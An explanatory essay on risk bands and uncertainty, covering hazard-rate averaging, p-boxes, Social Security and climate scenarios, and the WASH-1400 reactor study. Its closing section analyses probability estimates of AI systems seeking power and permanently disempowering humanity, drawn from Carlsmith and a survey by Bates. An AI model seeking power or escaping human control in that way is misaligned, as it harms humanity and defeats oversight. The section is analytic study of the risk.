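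The average is higher than the central run because the hazard rate can be much further above 0.003 than below it. For a lognormal distribution, the average is the median times the exponential of half the variance:

0.003 × exp(1.539 / 2) = 0.0065

Entering 0.0065 in the formula for R(30) would give 18%, which is too high. A facility with a hazard rate of 0.1 already has a 95% chance of a release within thirty years, so doubling its rate adds almost nothing to its risk. The analyst has to calculate R(30) for each possible rate first and average afterwards, which gives 14.6%. (Capping p2 at 1 lowers this by about a tenth of a percentage point.)

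Deciding whether to buy a safeguard is also a bet. The third safeguard described earlier, which would halve the hazard rate, saves €15,000 a year if the central rate is right, but an expected €32,000 a year using the average rate. If it costs €20,000 a year, it is worth buying based on the average rate but not the central one.

The average depends heavily on the probabilities of extreme values, which are usually the least reliable part of a distribution. EPA's staff paper has an example with 100 soil samples. Ninety-seven contain 1 part per million of a pollutant, and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, but the average is about 19, almost all of it due to those three samples. (The paper gives the average as 1.947, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

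Changing the distribution for the storage facility also changes its average, even though the band and the central run stay the same. If the low and high values are hard limits, with all values between them equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 12%. If the inputs are lognormal and rise and fall together perfectly, it is about 22%. An analyst who reports an average therefore also needs to report the distributions and correlations used to calculate it.

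A correct average probability is enough to estimate the risk at one facility, but not the risk that several will have releases. Suppose the owner has two identical facilities with the same unknown hazard rate. The chance that both will have a release within thirty years is 4.8%, because, as with the two pumps, the rate is high for both or low for both. Squaring 14.6% gives only 2.1% because it ignores this shared rate. An insurer covering a hundred such facilities could charge the right average premium and still hold far too little money if the rate turns out to be high.

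The midpoint, 37%, isn't the answer to any of these questions. Under the independent distributions it lies at about the 91st percentile, so the true risk is about ten times as likely to be below it as above it. Lowering the optimistic edge tenfold, from 0.6% to 0.06%, also lowers the midpoint by less than a third of a percentage point, because the midpoint is little more than half the pessimistic edge.

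The midpoint also depends on the scale. The midpoint of the two hazard rates is 0.0226 a year, which gives a thirty-year risk of 49%. The midpoint of the two probabilities is 6.7% on a logarithmic scale and 12% on a log-odds scale. All four midpoints come from the same two runs, which provide no basis for preferring one over another.

Someone who was certain that one of the two extreme sets of values was exactly true, and thought both equally likely, would be right to put the probability of a release at 37%. They would have no use for the central run, because they would know that its best-guess values were wrong.

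## Setting bounds when the distributions are unknown

The coverage figures for the storage facility depend on distributions and correlations that the analyst had to choose. An analyst with no basis for choosing them can still set limits on the risk. If f, p1 and p2 certainly lie within their ranges, the hazard rate must lie between 0.0002 and 0.045, and the thirty-year risk between 0.6% and 74%. This method, called interval arithmetic, gives no information about where the true values lie within those ranges.

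The result is certain only if the input ranges are certain. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) cites research in which people's 98% ranges missed the truth 20% to 45% of the time, so an expert's plausible extreme is not a sure limit. The only sure limits on p2 are 0 and 1. If we use those limits and keep the ranges for f and p1, the thirty-year risk could be anything from 0% to 95%.

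Interval arithmetic can also give needlessly wide results when the same unknown appears twice in a formula. Suppose the analyst wants to know how much the third safeguard, which would halve the hazard rate, would reduce it. Subtracting the range for the new rate (0.0001 to 0.0225) from the range for the old one gives −0.0223 to 0.0449, as if the safeguard might make releases more frequent. The negative value comes from pairing a low old rate with a high new one, which can't happen because the new rate is always half the old one. The reduction is also half the old rate, so it lies between 0.0001 and 0.0225.

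### When nobody knows how two failures are connected

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published limits in 1935 on the chance that two events both happen. With a for the probability of A and b for the probability of B:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens, so the smaller of their probabilities is the upper limit. The lower limit is above zero only when their probabilities add up to more than 1. If A happens 70% of the time and B 60%, they must coincide at least 30% of the time, because the two add up to 130%, which is 30 points more than 100%.

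Suppose the experts had estimated how often each safeguard fails in a fire without considering what happens to the other. They put the first at 0.10 to 0.40 and the second at 0.05 to 0.45. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is between 0.005 and 0.18. With no assumption about how the failures are related, it is between 0 and 0.40, and at the upper limit the second safeguard fails every time the first one does. With the range for f included, the thirty-year risk runs from 0.6% to 74% under independence and from 0% to 95% without assuming independence.

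Partial knowledge can narrow the range. If the analyst is confident that the second safeguard is never more likely to hold in a fire that has defeated the first, the chance of both failing is at least as high as it would be under independence. The thirty-year risk then runs from 0.6% to 95%. Lowering the upper bound requires evidence about how often the second safeguard holds in fires that defeat the first, which is why the original question about p2 was conditional.

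A similar limit applies to coverage. Suppose each of the three inputs has a range with an 80% chance of containing its true value. The band can miss the true risk only if at least one input lies outside its range. The chance of that is at most 20% + 20% + 20% = 60%, so the band has at least a 40% chance of containing the true risk, whatever the distributions and correlations. With independent lognormal inputs, that chance was 97%. If each range has only a 65% chance of containing the true value, the three chances of a miss add up to 105%, and the analyst can't guarantee any coverage.

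Trying different correlations can miss the worst case. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies two lognormal quantities, with medians of 2 and 5, and calculates how often the product exceeds 14. A simulation that treats the quantities as independent gives 6.5%. If they rise and fall together perfectly, the result is about twice that. The maximum is 25%, because two quantities can be related in ways that a correlation coefficient doesn't describe, such as being linked only at their high values.

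### Building and reading a probability box

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of limits on an unknown cumulative distribution, the curve that shows the chance of a quantity being at or below each value. Suppose three fire stations share the storage facility's calls equally. Their crews take 5 to 20, 10 to 25 and 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, but nobody knows more than that. (Shevchenko and Peters use the same three ranges in an abstract example.)

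To draw the left edge of the box, the analyst assumes every crew is as fast as possible. The curve rises by a third at 5 minutes, another third at 10 and the last third at 15. For the right edge, the analyst assumes every crew is as slow as possible, so the same rises come at 20, 25 and 30 minutes. The true curve lies between the two edges.

If the second safeguard can hold back a fire for 22 minutes, the analyst reads the box at 22. The left edge is at 100% and the right edge at 33%, so the crew arrives in time on between a third and all of the calls. Only the first station's crew is certain to arrive in time. The analyst can also read across the box at a given height. At 50%, the box runs from 10 to 25 minutes, so the median arrival time is within that range.

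The edges of the box slope because of variability, here the differences between stations, and the box is wide because of ignorance about each crew. Timing the crews would narrow the box, but its edges would still slope because stations answer different calls.

The storage facility's original band is also a p-box if the quantity is the waiting time until the first release. The pessimistic curve is the left edge and the optimistic curve is the right edge. The edges reach 50% at 15 and about 3,500 years, so the median wait is somewhere between those values. If the hazard rate were known exactly, the edges would merge into one sloping curve. If the first release were certain to occur on a fixed but unknown date between years 10 and 40, the edges would be vertical lines at those two years.

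Two curves are enough here because only the hazard rate is unknown. For a bell curve whose average and spread are both uncertain, Ferson and colleagues need four, with each edge following one curve for part of its length and another for the rest. A p-box also includes curves that the analyst may know to be impossible. The storage facility's box includes a curve in which the risk stays below 1% for almost thirty years and then jumps to 74%, although a constant hazard rate could not produce that jump.

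### What a uniform distribution adds

Many analysts who know only a quantity's range assume a uniform distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely. Ferson asked members of a risk analysis mailing list to multiply a number between 0.2 and 0.4 by another between 0.3 and 0.5, given no other information. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied used interval arithmetic and got a range of 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third proposed a probabilistic method, usually a Monte Carlo simulation with uniform distributions.

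The simulation gives the same limits but makes middle results much more likely than extreme ones, which nothing in the question justifies. With independent uniform inputs, the top fifth of the range gets only about 5% of the probability. In the fire station example, uniform arrival times give a 24% chance that the crew takes more than 22 minutes, while the p-box allows any chance from 0% to 67%.

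The results from a uniform distribution also depend on how the quantity is expressed. The experts think a triggering event happens once every 4 to 25 years. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly over the yearly rate, from 0.04 to 0.25, there is a 71% chance that the rate is above the best guess of 0.10. Spreading it evenly over the gap between events gives a 29% chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a similar example from climate science, where the speed at which ice falls through a cloud is inversely related to the time it stays there, so a distribution that is uniform over one can't be uniform over the other.

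Ferson lists ten problems that Monte Carlo simulation can't formally solve, and attributes them to analysts using precise distributions without evidence or wrongly modeling the connections between inputs. For example, he multiplies a number known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 by a lognormal quantity with a median of 5. A simulation that gives the first number a uniform distribution puts the chance of a product below 1 at about 15%, but it could be as high as 50%. Simulation can also go wrong when an analyst works backwards from a result to an input. An analyst who knows how doses of a chemical and the resulting risks vary across a population might divide one simulated distribution by the other to find how the chemical's potency varies between people. Drawing the two independently exaggerates this variation, because people with high doses also tend to have high risks.

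These objections are strongest when a distribution is meant to describe real frequencies, such as how often a crew arrives late. Ferson assumes that risk analysis should deal only with frequencies, though he concedes that most probability theorists had abandoned that view. He also accepts that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number. The storage facility's p2 is such a number, so a distribution for it can fairly represent what an analyst believes, as long as nobody mistakes it for data.

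### One probability or a set of them

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which they revise as evidence comes in, and many of them see no need for bounds. On this view, an owner deciding whether to buy a safeguard already acts as if the risk were above or below the level that justifies its price, so the owner may as well state the probability and check that it is consistent with other decisions. Bounds that assume very little are also often too wide to help. For example, an owner can't tell from a range of 0% to 95% whether the risk exceeds 5%.

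Supporters of imprecise probability represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. Supporters argue that a single probability doesn't show how little a person knows. Someone who has watched a fair coin land a hundred times and someone who knows nothing about a possibly biased coin may both put the chance of heads at 50%. With sets, all of the first person's distributions would give heads a 50% chance, while the second person's could give it anything from 0% to 100%.

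Bayesians reply that the difference shows up in how the two people would learn. One more toss would barely change an opinion based on a hundred tosses, but it could change the other person's considerably. That answers the charge that Bayesians can't represent ignorance, but the analyst still has to choose a starting distribution. A middle course is to try several and report how the answer varies. With the distributions in the previous section, the average thirty-year risk came out at 12%, 15% or 22%. That range is much narrower than 0.6% to 74%, so it is less certain to contain every answer a reasonable person might give. According to Shevchenko and Peters, some writers think this kind of Bayesian check makes p-boxes unnecessary.

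Complete ignorance also makes learning impossible. Suppose the second safeguard is either sound, and fails 5% of realistic tests, or defective, and fails 45%. One failed test then multiplies the odds that it is defective by nine. If the committee's starting probabilities of a defect ranged from 10% to 50%, they now range from 50% to 90%. But a starting range of 0% to 100% would stay the same, because no evidence can change the mind of a member who was already certain. The statistician Peter Walley proposes starting with a slightly narrower range. A range of 1% to 99% becomes 88% to almost 100% after three failures in a row.

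Another objection concerns decisions made one after the other. In a version of an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, someone who knows nothing about a coin is offered two bets. One loses €10 on heads and wins €15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet has an expected value anywhere from −€10 to €15, so refusing it seems reasonable. But accepting both guarantees a profit of €5. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both, but he later acknowledged that at least one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this rule has odd consequences in other cases, so the objection is weaker but not fully answered.

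### Choosing with only a range

Suppose the storage facility's owner can do nothing, buy the third safeguard for €20,000 a year, or spend €100,000 a year to move most of the material elsewhere, which cuts the hazard rate by 90%. A release still costs €10 million. The table gives the yearly price plus expected yearly losses for each option.

| Option | At the optimistic hazard rate | At the pessimistic hazard rate |
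|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €2,000 | €450,000 |
| Install a third safeguard | €21,000 | €245,000 |
| Move most of the material | €100,200 | €145,000 |

An option is dominated if another is at least as good at every hazard rate within the bounds and better at some. None of these three is dominated, since each is the cheapest somewhere in the range. Doing nothing is cheapest below a rate of 0.004, the safeguard between 0.004 and 0.02, and moving the material above 0.02. If a rival firm offered an equally effective safeguard for €30,000, the owner could reject it without knowing the hazard rate, because it would cost €10,000 more than the first safeguard at every rate. The owner would have to compare the two safeguards rate by rate to see this, since the rival's total costs run from €31,000 to €255,000, which overlaps with the range for the cheaper one.

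The worst-case rule is to choose the option with the lowest cost at the pessimistic edge, so the owner would move the material. This protects against the largest expected loss, but it makes the choice depend on the most extreme input values. If the high value of p2 were 0.19 instead of 0.45, the same rule would select the third safeguard. The problem is worse when the analyst builds the range from the lowest and highest values any expert gave, because one very unsure expert can then determine the decision.

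A weighted mix combines the optimistic and pessimistic edges. If the pessimistic edge gets 25% of the weight, doing nothing costs €114,000, moving the material €111,400 and the third safeguard €77,000, so the owner would install the safeguard. If each edge gets half the weight, moving the material is cheapest at €122,600, compared with €133,000 for the safeguard.

The range gives no basis for choosing the weight. Because these costs rise in proportion to the hazard rate, a 25% weight gives the same answer as assuming a rate of 0.0114, nearly four times the central rate. A Bayesian could fairly say that the owner has adopted a single estimate after all. But the owner doesn't have to defend exactly 25%, since any weight between about 8.5% and 44% favours the third safeguard.

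## Official projections set beside probabilities

Every year the trustees of Social Security, the US public pension and disability system, publish two ranges for the same quantities, one based on different assumptions and one on probabilities. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* projects the system's finances over 75 years under low-cost (optimistic), intermediate (central) and high-cost (pessimistic) scenarios. An appendix compares these scenarios with 5,000 simulations. The trustees explain that the simulations estimate how likely outcomes are to fall between the low-cost and high-cost scenarios, which the scenarios themselves don't indicate.

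Each scenario generally moves an input to a fixed long-run value and keeps it there. The simulations instead let birth rates, death rates, immigration, wages, prices, unemployment, interest rates and disability vary from year to year. An equation for each input links its value to earlier years and adds a random change, based on how much the input varied in the past. The equations use records that span from about 25 years to more than 100. Since 2021, the long-run averages have also varied between simulations, so in some of them birth rates stay persistently low rather than dipping for a few years. Without the random changes, the equations would reproduce the intermediate scenario.

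| Measure | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost | Middle 95% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year the combined reserves run out | 2048 | 2034 | 2032 | 2032 to 2039 |
| 75-year balance, % of taxable payroll | −0.64 | −4.42 | −9.42 | Inside the scenario range |
| Cost in 2100, % of taxable payroll | 13.0 | 20.0 | 32.5 | Inside the scenario range |

Taxable payroll is the total earnings subject to the Social Security tax. The 75-year balance compares the system's income and reserves with its costs over that period, including the cost of ending with a year's worth of reserves.

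For four of the appendix's six measures, the three in the table and the year after which costs permanently exceed income, the scenario range contains the simulated 95% range, and so at least 95% of the simulated results. For the other two, at least one end of the simulated 95% range lies outside the scenario range.

In *Social Security Update*, a presentation to consulting actuaries, Social Security staff members Glenn, Nickerson and Schultz (2026) find that the two ranges for each year's cost roughly coincide. The same pair of scenarios can therefore have about 95% coverage for one result, more for another and possibly less for a third, so a coverage figure means little unless the analyst names the result it applies to.

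### Why the simulated range is usually narrower

One reason the Social Security Trustees give is the compounding described earlier. In the high-cost scenario, every input that affects cost raises it, while in a simulation low birth rates may coincide with fast wage growth.

A second reason applies to results that accumulate over many years. The high-cost scenario has high costs in every year, but a simulation with an extremely high cost in 2050 may have a more ordinary one in 2080. The line that marks the simulations' 97.5th percentile in each year doesn't follow any single simulation, and very few simulations have an average cost above the line's average. Suppose the costs in two years follow independent bell curves with the same spread. Each cost has a 2.5% chance of exceeding its own 97.5th percentile, but their average has only a 0.3% chance of exceeding the average of those two percentiles.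 Real costs in neighbouring years are closely related, so averaging two of them would reduce the chance much less, but the 75-year balance averages costs over many more years.

Both ranges for the year when reserves run out start in 2032, but the scenarios' range ends nine years later than the simulations'. This is partly because each equal reduction in the yearly shortfall delays the date by more than the one before. At the start of 2026, the reserves equalled 151% of a year's cost, or roughly 23% of a year's taxable payroll. Ignoring interest and growth, a yearly shortfall of 3% of payroll would use them up in under eight years, 2% in eleven or twelve, and 1% in 23. A scenario that combines every favourable assumption can therefore delay the date by many years.

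### When the simulations fall outside the scenarios

The clearest explanation for simulated results outside the scenario range comes from the trust fund ratio, which the Trustees plot separately. This ratio is the system's reserves divided by its cost for the year. To extend it past the date when reserves run out, the Trustees calculate how much the system would have had to borrow to keep paying full benefits, although the law doesn't let it borrow.

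The low-cost scenario assumes high real interest rates (interest after inflation), and the high-cost scenario assumes low ones. High rates help a fund that has savings, but they make a fund's debt grow faster. If a fund borrowed $1 billion a year for fifty years, it would owe about $64 billion at 1% interest and $113 billion at 3%. The high-cost scenario therefore combines large yearly shortfalls with low rates, which keep the debt down. The simulations set interest rates almost independently of costs, so some combine large shortfalls with high rates and end up deeper in debt than the high-cost scenario.

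The pessimistic set doesn't produce the largest debt, which would require pairing high costs with high interest rates. This pairing matters less for the 75-year balance because the Trustees divide the shortfall by payroll, and interest affects both.

Interest rates can't explain both of the measures in the appendix that fall outside, because they don't affect a single year's cost, and one of the measures is the cost in the 75th year as a share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces). Figures elsewhere in the report suggest another cause. The Social Security Trustees put the 75-year deficit at 0.64% of payroll or 0.24% of GDP in the low-cost scenario, and at 9.42% of payroll or 3.14% of GDP in the high-cost one. A percentage point of payroll is therefore worth about 0.38 points of GDP in the low-cost scenario but only 0.33 in the high-cost one. Converting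 costs to shares of GDP raises the low end relative to the high end, which brings the scenarios closer together.

The other measure is the 75-year shortfall in today's dollars, which is $29.3 trillion in the intermediate scenario. Low interest rates make distant shortfalls larger in today's dollars, so on their own they should raise the high-cost figure, not lower it. The result also depends on how fast wages and the workforce grow. The Trustees say other factors contribute to the differences, but they don't say how much each factor contributes for this measure.

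### How far to trust the simulations

Measured against the simulations, the scenario band is too wide for the year when reserves run out and for the 75-year balance, about right for a single year's cost as a share of payroll, and too narrow on at least one side for the remaining two measures. But the simulations could be wrong too, because they hold retirement, marriage, divorce and labour force participation fixed and use history to estimate how much the other inputs can change. The Social Security Trustees warn that the true range of uncertainty may be larger, because future shifts will probably include some that the historical records don't fully reflect.

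The simulations also take their central values from the intermediate scenario, so a mistake there moves the whole distribution. In 2026, the Trustees lowered their long-run birth rate from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman, which on its own worsened the 75-year balance by 0.33 percentage points. According to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic fertility projections*, the Census Bureau projects a rate of 1.61 by 2045, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes a long-run rate of 1.53. If further reductions had a proportional effect, a rate of 1.53 would worsen the balance by about another half a point. That is small compared with a scenario range of almost nine points, but it is a larger share of a narrower probability band. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, welcomes the lower birth rate but finds the Trustees' assumptions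 about productivity and mortality unpersuasive.

In an earlier comparison, two models produced ranges of similar width but different position. Meyerson (2015), in *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security*, a briefing for Congress, reported that reserves would run out in 2028 in that period's high-cost scenario and never in the low-cost one. The Social Security actuaries' simulations gave an 80% chance of a date between 2030 and 2040, while the CBO's gave an 80% chance of one between 2028 and 2037. Meyerson concluded that the likely range was smaller than the span between the scenarios. Both simulated ranges are much narrower than "2028 or later", but neither model included every source of uncertainty.

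The Social Security Trustees don't always distinguish scenario ranges from probability ranges. In the main part of their 2026 report, they say costs are unlikely to fall outside the scenario range because the scenarios cover a wide range of assumptions. That breadth doesn't establish the claim, but the simulations give it better support, at least for costs as a share of payroll.

The choice of range hardly affects the most pressing decision. The retirement fund, which is legally separate from the disability fund, runs out in 2031, 2032 or 2035 depending on the scenario, so Congress would have to act within about a decade under any of them. The scenario matters more for the disability fund, which runs out in 2049 in the high-cost scenario but stays solvent for the full 75 years in the other two.

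### Why climate scenarios came without probabilities

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and gave none of them a probability. Emissions depend on population, technology and policy, and some readers of the scenarios would set that policy. A government that wants to know what would happen if it did nothing needs a projection that assumes this, however likely it is to act.

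The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that policymakers couldn't judge how serious a threat was without some idea of its probability. If the experts didn't supply one, he argued, readers would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to develop the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences usually rest on repeated measurements, and that the twenty-first century can't be repeated. They thought that probabilities for social and political developments would give a false impression of knowledge.

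The later history of one scenario gives some support to Schneider. Climate researchers label many scenarios by their radiative forcing in 2100, the extra heating of the planet compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. Researchers developed the highest of the main scenarios, with a forcing of 8.5, as a plausible future in which forcing was higher than in about 90% of the scenarios published by 2007. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that this ranking doesn't imply a 10% chance of reaching 8.5, because nobody had designed the published scenarios to be equally likely. If a research group published ten more high-emission scenarios, 8.5 would rank lower without becoming any more probable.

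A scenario's story and its forcing also have different probabilities. The original version assumed a large population with low incomes, while a later one reached about the same forcing with a smaller, richer population that used a lot of energy. The forcing could therefore be plausible even if one of these stories is not.

### What later estimates give for the highest pathway

To estimate the probabilities, Sarofim and colleagues started from 10,000 emission projections based on experts' judgments about population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output in each country. They ran each projection through a simple climate model with 1,001 sets of parameters, which gave about ten million results. The table shows how many exceeded each level of forcing.

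| Forcing above (watts per square metre) | In 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.5% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 7.0 | 7.2% | 22% | 32% |
| 4.5 | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| 2.6 | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 1.9 | 100% | 98% | 91% |

Forcing in the main scenarios runs from 1.9 to 8.5 in 2100. By these estimates, that range covers more than 99% of the results, so it is much wider than the 90% range of 3.3 to 7.1. The same two levels cover only about 91% of the results in 2150 and 71% in 2300. Forcing in the highest scenario doesn't stay at 8.5 after 2100, though, and it remains above the 95th percentile of the simulations throughout.

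The probability also depends on which event the analyst chooses. The chance that carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 exceed those of the later high scenario is about 3 in 10,000, compared with 5 in 1,000 for a forcing above 8.5. The forcing is more likely mainly because warming may cause natural systems to absorb less carbon dioxide or release more methane than expected, so somewhat lower emissions could still produce it. Showing that the world is very unlikely to burn enough coal to reach the scenario's emissions therefore does not show that a forcing above 8.5 is equally unlikely.

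The high scenario is useful even if its probability is only half a per cent. Sarofim and colleagues argue that researchers need results for a very warm world to estimate how damage grows with temperature, and that a climate simulated for 2100 can represent one that arrives in 2150. They suggest treating a chance of 1% as high enough to matter for general climate policy, but accept that others might choose a different threshold. A planner who wants to know how bad things could get can use an improbable scenario, as long as nobody presents it as the expected future.

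These probabilities don't settle the original dispute. They depend on experts' judgments, which tend to produce ranges that are too narrow, and on what the experts expected governments to do. Sarofim and colleagues also acknowledge that probabilities of rare events are especially difficult to estimate. The scenario range is wider than one group's 90% range, but scenarios meant to show the effects of different policies don't need to have any particular probability of containing the actual outcome.

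### Scenarios that change with each release

Central banks use another set of climate scenarios, from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), to test how banks and insurers would cope with climate change and climate policy. The NGFS has published several releases since 2020, each with results from three models of the economy, energy and climate. The gap between an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario in one release shows the effect of different policies, but both scenarios may change in the next release.

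In *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?*, Pui, Werner and colleagues (2026) compared 254 variables across four releases, five scenarios and three models. They separated the spread between scenarios from the spread between models, and split the changes between releases into two parts. The first is revised starting values, where a new release gives a different figure for the same past year. The second, which they call recalibration, is the change in how the same model projects the same scenario after the starting year.

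| Comparison | 2020 to 2025 | 2020 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values spread more than scenarios | Nearly 80% of variables | 23% |
| Starting values spread more than models | Over 40% | 13% |
| Recalibration spreads more than scenarios | 85% | Nearly half |
| Recalibration spreads more than models | About half | About a third |

To illustrate the first row, suppose one release puts a country's 2020 steel production at 100 million tonnes and the next puts it at 106 million. Within each release, all the scenarios start from the same figure and differ by only 2 million tonnes after five years. A bank that bases its band on the scenarios of a single release gets a width of 2 million tonnes, but the next release could shift the whole band by 6 million.

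Some of the ratios are very large because the scenarios have hardly separated after five years. For close to 20% of the variables, the spread in starting values was at least twenty times the spread between scenarios. A ratio that large may reflect how little the scenarios differ at first more than how poor the data are. By 2050, policies have had time to take effect, and the spread in starting values exceeds the spread between scenarios for fewer than a quarter of the variables.

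For short-term financial tests, then, a band drawn from one release is often too narrow to show how far the published figures might move. This doesn't mean the band fails to contain the actual outcome, since Pui and colleagues didn't test the scenarios against what happened, and the NGFS doesn't offer them as forecasts. Older releases may also contain errors that later ones corrected, so an analyst who adds the full spread between releases to a new band could be counting uncertainty that better data have already removed.

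### The reactor study and its review

WASH-1400, the American reactor study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, gave a probability band instead of a range of scenarios. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. To calculate error bounds for that estimate, the study assigned lognormal distributions to component failure rates and used Monte Carlo simulation.

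The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but was certain the error bounds were too narrow, though it couldn't say by how much. Its reasons included inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty from one step of the calculation to the next. The group still thought the general method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more widely.

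One of the study's techniques shows how a calculation can hide ignorance. The authors had little evidence of how closely some failures with a possible shared cause were connected. For these, they multiplied the separate probabilities to get a lower limit, used the smaller probability as an upper limit, and took the geometric mean of the two limits as the central value. For two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times, the limits are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The central value is about 1 in 32,000, which comes from the formula and not from evidence about the safeguards.

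The study's central estimate of 50 per million a year has held up fairly well against later detailed studies, which gave a range of 4 to 100 per million for 61 American reactors. But those studies used much the same approach, so they might share some of its omissions. The review group judged the band too narrow after examining the data and methods, not because of the spread between plants.

### What a single outcome can show

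In March 1979, a few months after the review, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. Over that period, the chance of at least one core melt was about 2.5% at the study's central rate and 12% at five times that rate, so the accident multiplied the odds in favour of the higher rate by almost five. But the study looks worst immediately after an accident. Over the 3,840 reactor-years in the longer American record described earlier, the chance of at least one core melt at the central rate is about 17%, which makes a single accident much less surprising.

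The molten fuel at Three Mile Island also stayed inside the reactor vessel, whereas WASH-1400 had assumed that a melting core would melt through it. People could reasonably disagree about whether this was the event whose probability the study had estimated.

A band's coverage is hard to check even when outcomes can be measured exactly. Suppose the coverage is either 80% or 95%. An outcome inside the band multiplies the odds in favour of 95% by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. An outcome outside multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.20/0.05, or four, which is still far from proof. Shifting the odds towards 95% by a factor of ten would take fourteen independent outcomes in a row inside the band.

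Nobody can quickly collect fourteen independent outcomes for Social Security. A generation with few children affects costs for decades, so checking a projection against costs in 2051 would add little to checking it against costs in 2050. According to Glenn and colleagues, the last fifteen reports all projected that reserves would run out between 2033 and 2035. Those reports share most of their data and methods, so their agreement doesn't show that the date is right. Congress may well change taxes or benefits before then, in which case nobody will observe when the reserves would have run out under present law.

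Climate projections have the same problem, since a warning about high emissions may help to prevent them. Suppose that forcing in 2100 turns out to be 5 watts per square metre. This would fit an estimate that forcing had a 0.5% chance of reaching 8.5, but also the mistaken reading that it had a 10% chance, which still leaves a 90% chance of staying below 8.5. Staying below 8.5 would multiply the odds in favour of the lower estimate by only about 1.1.

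## Testing published estimates of AI risk

Nobody has records of how often advanced AI systems escape human control, as reactor analysts have for pump failures, so estimates of that risk rest on judgment at nearly every step. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out his judgments one by one, which makes his estimate easier to test than most. He asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems will permanently take power from humanity against its wishes, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces what humanity could achieve in the long term.

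The systems Carlsmith has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans based on a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining power would achieve. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column, which is not his, shows what the overall estimate would be if that premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

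| Premise | Probability | Overall estimate if the premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
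| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but his announcement didn't include new probabilities for the premises.

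Changing a single premise would have pushed the estimate past 10% only if premise 3 or premise 5 had risen from 40% to at least 78%. Raising any other premise to 100% would not have been enough. But raising each of the first five by about a seventh has the same effect, with 65% becoming 74% and 40% becoming 46%. Two people could therefore differ only slightly on each premise and still reach totals that differ by a factor of two.

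### A band from low and high inputs

Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He doesn't list the values, so readers can't work out which premises account for the width of the range. Moderate probabilities can produce a range this wide. Six premises at 46% each give about 1%, six at 61% give 5%, and six at 86% give 40%. Carlsmith adds that his own central estimate varies tenfold, between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind.

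A survey by Bates, whose background is in health economics, provides inputs for a band that other people can check. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), he put a version of Carlsmith's questions to 42 readers of online AI risk forums, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that someone will invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They set no deadline for the catastrophe and added a step to exclude disasters that people deliberately cause with AI.

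| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | 0.98 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% | 1.04 |
| Nobody deliberately directs AGI towards a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% | 1.11 |
| AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 1.01 |
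| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% | 1.33 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 1.04 |
| All six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% | 1.58 |

Taking the lower figure at every step gives 18.3%, and taking the higher gives 30.2%. The disempowerment step accounts for more than half the width of that band on a logarithmic scale. If both groups had answered 57% at that step, the band would run only from 18.3% to 22.7%. So the experts in this survey were more worried mainly because they doubted that people could stop a dangerous system once it had the means to do damage. The two groups differed much less about how hard it is to build a safe system.

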